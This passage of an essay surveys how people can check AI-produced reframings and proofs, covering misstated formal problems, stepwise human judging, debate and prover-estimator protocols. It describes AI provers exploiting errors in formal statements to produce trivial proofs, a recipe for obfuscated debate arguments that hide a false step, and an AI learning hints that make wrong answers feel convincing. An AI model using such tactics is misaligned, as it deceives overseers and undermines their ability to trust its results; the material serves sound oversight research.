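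Other cases leave less doubt. The mathematician John Baez reports that on problem 480, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. Igor Rivin's *From 67% to 97%* (2026) describes a test in which Aristotle wrote both the formal statements and the proofs for 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. It produced complete proofs for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its statements matched the book's problems.

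One of these problems is to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way, if you can use both pans of the scales. To weigh an object of 5, you put it on one pan with the 3 and the 1, and put the 9 on the other. Aristotle proved that there is always a way, but left out that there is only one. Rivin is promoting a rival tool, so he has a reason to stress Aristotle's failures, but anyone can confirm an omission like this one.

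In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap with proofs in ordinary language. Their AI system worked on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open on the website, and mathematicians gave a clear verdict on 200 of its answers. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 relied on different readings of the problem, which often made it trivial.

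About four in five of the correct answers therefore answered the wrong question. The rate is probably much lower for ordinary problems. A system that attempts hundreds of hard problems will mostly solve the ones that someone's mistake has made easy, so misread problems make up a large share of its successes. But a group searching through thousands of reframings would have the same trouble, because wrongly claiming that a hard problem reduces to another is one of the easiest ways to make it look solvable.

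### Who can compare the two questions

Whoever checks the reduction claim has to see both questions but doesn't have to follow the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard needed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to confirm that it compiled. But the theorem's statement takes only a few lines, so a mathematician who knows Lean can quickly see whether it allows zero.

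Other statements require much more reading, because Lean's main library doesn't yet define all the terms they use. According to Xena, one version of the Hodge conjecture depends on over 10,000 lines of extra code. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October 2026, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

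The proof is some evidence that the definitions are correct. The theorem lists every group of a certain kind, so if a faulty definition had made one entry wrong, the list would be incomplete and the theorem could not be proved. But a successful proof is good evidence only where a mistake in the definitions would probably make the statement false. In problem 124, letting the powers include 1 made the statement easier to prove.

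OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of the theorems it released in October, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, while its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who hears that a paper comes with Lean code might assume it does.

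Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives the best account of how formal statements go wrong. It describes a collection of 7,559 statements in which contributors have fixed 291 errors. In 140 cases, the person writing the Lean version misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a condition. Another 103 errors came from overlooking how Lean treats particular objects, and only nine were syntax errors such as misplaced brackets. The remaining 39 began in the source, which either left a convention unstated or contained a mistake.

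Every new statement in the collection needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Smaller projects have fewer reviewers. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 conjectures for testing AI systems, one author reviewed all the machine-translated statements.

Some of this checking can be split into small tasks. One faulty definition in the DeepMind collection was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, which are zero after the last term, and zero is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition. A helper who knew nothing about the conjecture could have discovered this by testing *x* + 1. The collection includes 2,144 small tests, which are good at exposing definitions that behave strangely but wouldn't reveal that a sensible statement describes an easier problem than the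 intended one.

It also helps if somebody writes the statement before anyone has a solution. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations uses the DeepMind collection's statement with only technical changes, so OpenAI didn't have to choose its own wording of the question.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) object that this Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof OpenAI published. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their objection doesn't undermine the theorem, since Lean checked a complete proof of it. But as with Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, the check doesn't cover the written argument.

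### Judges who saw one step of an argument

Proof assistants such as Lean can't check an argument about a film. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a test of whether people could check such arguments in pieces. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

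The judges, who hadn't read the review, saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and one weak step was enough to reject the whole argument. The researchers analysed 2,722 judgments about 49 claims, including some from simpler versions of the task. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. A step passed if its most sceptical judge, or one nearly as sceptical, gave it at least a 23% chance of holding. However, Ought chose these settings after seeing the data. A more natural rule, which passed a step if about three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely than not to hold, accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

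Judges disagreed widely about the same step, even when they saw the same evidence. Some true claims convinced everyone, but no false claim struck everyone as false. For most steps, including those supporting false claims, the average estimate was above 50%. The checks still caught something, since nine of the arguments for false claims had at least one step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the arguments for true claims.

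Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed the checks. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world even though China had banned the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and the political row over its reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. No subclaim connects the excitement with the politics. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

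This small reduction claim failed because establishing the subclaims didn't establish the main claim. The judges of that step saw the subclaims and the main claim side by side, so they could have noticed the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and you can't show that something is missing just by quoting. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations.

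In other cases, the judges reasoned sensibly from too little text. In two quotations, a reviewer called a group of activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seemed to support the claim that the activists were in high school. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the clues were too scattered through the review to fit into one short quotation.

The experiment shows that people can catch some bad arguments one step at a time, but it doesn't establish how often. Ought's staff wrote the arguments, which had at most about five steps, and the results depended heavily on the settings. Longer arguments would make the settings harder to choose. If judges wrongly reject one good step in ten, an argument with four good steps passes about 66% of the time, while one with 100 good steps passes about once in 38,000 times. A more lenient rule would accept more good arguments, but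 also more bad ones.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Long arguments would be a problem even with better judges. If each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be sound and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A careful checker could approve every step, and the argument would still probably contain a mistake. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, she would need to be about 99.99% sure of each step, a level of confidence people can rarely justify outside mathematics.

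Barnes and Christiano tested debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people can deliberately build obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both sides may know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong, so the honest side can't point it out to the judge.

One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has factored it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into 100 ranges, and asserts in each step that one range contains no factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so exactly one of these steps is false. If the debater chooses the ranges so that each is equally likely to contain the factor, every step is 99% likely to be true, but the conclusion is certainly false. The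 honest debater can't say which step to check without finding the factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, because the argument looks suspicious. They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and that nobody can settle. She then argues for two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

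If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true under the usual rules of logic. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again with a similar formula. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, only one of which is false.

Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones to a judge. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano show, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the right side. A judge who rejects every long argument that might hide a mistake will reject many good ones. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so it isn't clear how often these dishonest arguments would fool people who had enough time.

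A reframing that checkers understand reduces this problem. The colouring argument for the chessboard has about five steps, and if each is 99% likely to be sound, the whole argument is about 95% likely to be sound. But Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often rely on concepts that a layperson doesn't have. If the expert has to replace those concepts with steps the layperson can follow, the argument may become long enough for a mistake to go unnoticed again.

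### Asking for probabilities instead of the bad step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they examine that subclaim in the same way. A human judge settles the last one. In each round, Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error is large.

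In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could say that each range has a 99% chance of containing no factor, and that one of the ranges certainly contains a factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she will probably pick a range without it. Bob's estimate for that range is wrong by one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. She also loses the reward she would have received at the start if Bob had agreed with her overall claim.

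Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice could use, there is a Bob who can limit her gains in this way, on average, without much more computing power than she has. But the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few pieces at a time. The proof also constructs Bob by a method that requires the right answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

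An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, which makes ρ equal to 4. The table compares this with arguments in which every step must be sound.

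| Argument | Largest chance of a wrong conclusion if each part has a 1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of studies favour the drug | 4% |
| Four steps that must all be sound | 4% |
| A hundred steps that must all be sound | 100% |

The last row covers arguments like the one about RSA-2048, where the steps can't all be true together. An honest argument with 100 steps may be just as unstable, and the protocol can't distinguish them, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because false arguments still lose, although some true ones do too. They suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims, which depend on every step, and this kind of debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

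A short argument built on a good reframing is fairly stable, because ρ never has to exceed the number of parts. But the reduction claim must be one of the parts that Bob and the judge consider. Barnes and Christiano encountered debaters whose claims were each correct but misleading together, as in the argument about the banned film. They added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given all the subquestions and their answers, so that the honest side could challenge the connection between the claims.

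The paper's own main theorem was wrong in an earlier version because of how that version defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the team found and corrected the error. Someone who checked only whether each line followed from the last could easily have taken the definition for granted.

### When a wrong idea feels right

People who check a reframing may have an "Aha!" moment of their own, which is some evidence that the reframing is right. In 2016, Carola Salvi and her colleagues compared answers that came to people suddenly with answers they had worked out step by step. On word puzzles, about 94% of the sudden answers were correct, compared with 78% of the others. On visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 63%. Part of the difference arose because some people working step by step guessed as time ran out.

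In 2020, Ruben Laukkonen and his colleagues showed that a feeling of insight can also make people more likely to believe a claim it doesn't support. They asked 300 people to rate how true various statements were. Some statements came with an anagram to solve, which provided no evidence for the statement. People still rated these statements as more true, even when they were false, and the effect was strongest when solving the anagram had given them an "Aha!" moment.

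In 2022, Hilary Grimmer and her colleagues led people to have insights that were wrong. In two experiments with 300 people in total, participants first saw words on a theme and then tried to solve anagrams. Some of the anagrams looked like another word on that theme but had a different solution. Participants quite often gave the wrong word and reported an "Aha!" moment, although it was usually weaker than when they were right.

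These findings are compatible because Grimmer's puzzles, unlike Salvi's, were designed to produce false insights. An overseer may be in a similar position to Grimmer's participants if training rewards an AI system for convincing her, because the system could learn which hints make a wrong answer feel like an insight. Participants in these experiments didn't have to check an argument, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

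Short steps give some protection against being swayed by a clever idea, since a person who sees only "stand the candle in the wax" has little to get excited about. The person who compares the original problem with the new one is more exposed, because she sees the whole reframing. She could write down what the original question requires before seeing the new one. For the candle problem, her list would include "the candle must be fixed to the wall", and she could check the drip tray idea against that requirement even if the idea impressed her.

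### Questions that nobody can state exactly

For the chessboard, people can state the reduction claim exactly and prove it. Mathematicians can't always do this, even with their own problems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system proved one version of a vaguely worded question, and nobody knew at first whether it was the version Erdős had intended. On problem 75, Feng and colleagues found that the website had copied Erdős correctly but that he had misstated the problem himself. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians have to use his other papers to work out what he meant.

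A village council that wants a footbridge can at least answer questions. Barnes and Christiano let their debaters ask someone what the problem meant. That person didn't see the debate, so they couldn't adjust the question to suit one side. A council could appoint someone similar, who could confirm that "cheaper" means cheaper over thirty years. But she might not know whether the council would accept a bridge that closes every winter, because nobody had thought of it. The council would then have to decide what it wanted, and it might decide that cost was the wrong question.

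In ethics, stating the reduction claim exactly may be as hard as the original question. Suppose the council wants to treat its residents fairly, and somebody turns this into spending the same amount on each. There is no agreed definition of fairness to compare with the new rule, so whether the rule captures fairness is itself a moral question. People can still test the rule on particular cases, as a helper can test a definition on *x* + 1. If the bridge has steps, a resident who uses a wheelchair gets an equal share of the spending but still can't cross the river. Most people would say the rule leaves something out. But residents may disagree about the test cases as well as the rule, whereas everyone agrees that the coefficients of *x* + 1 are odd.
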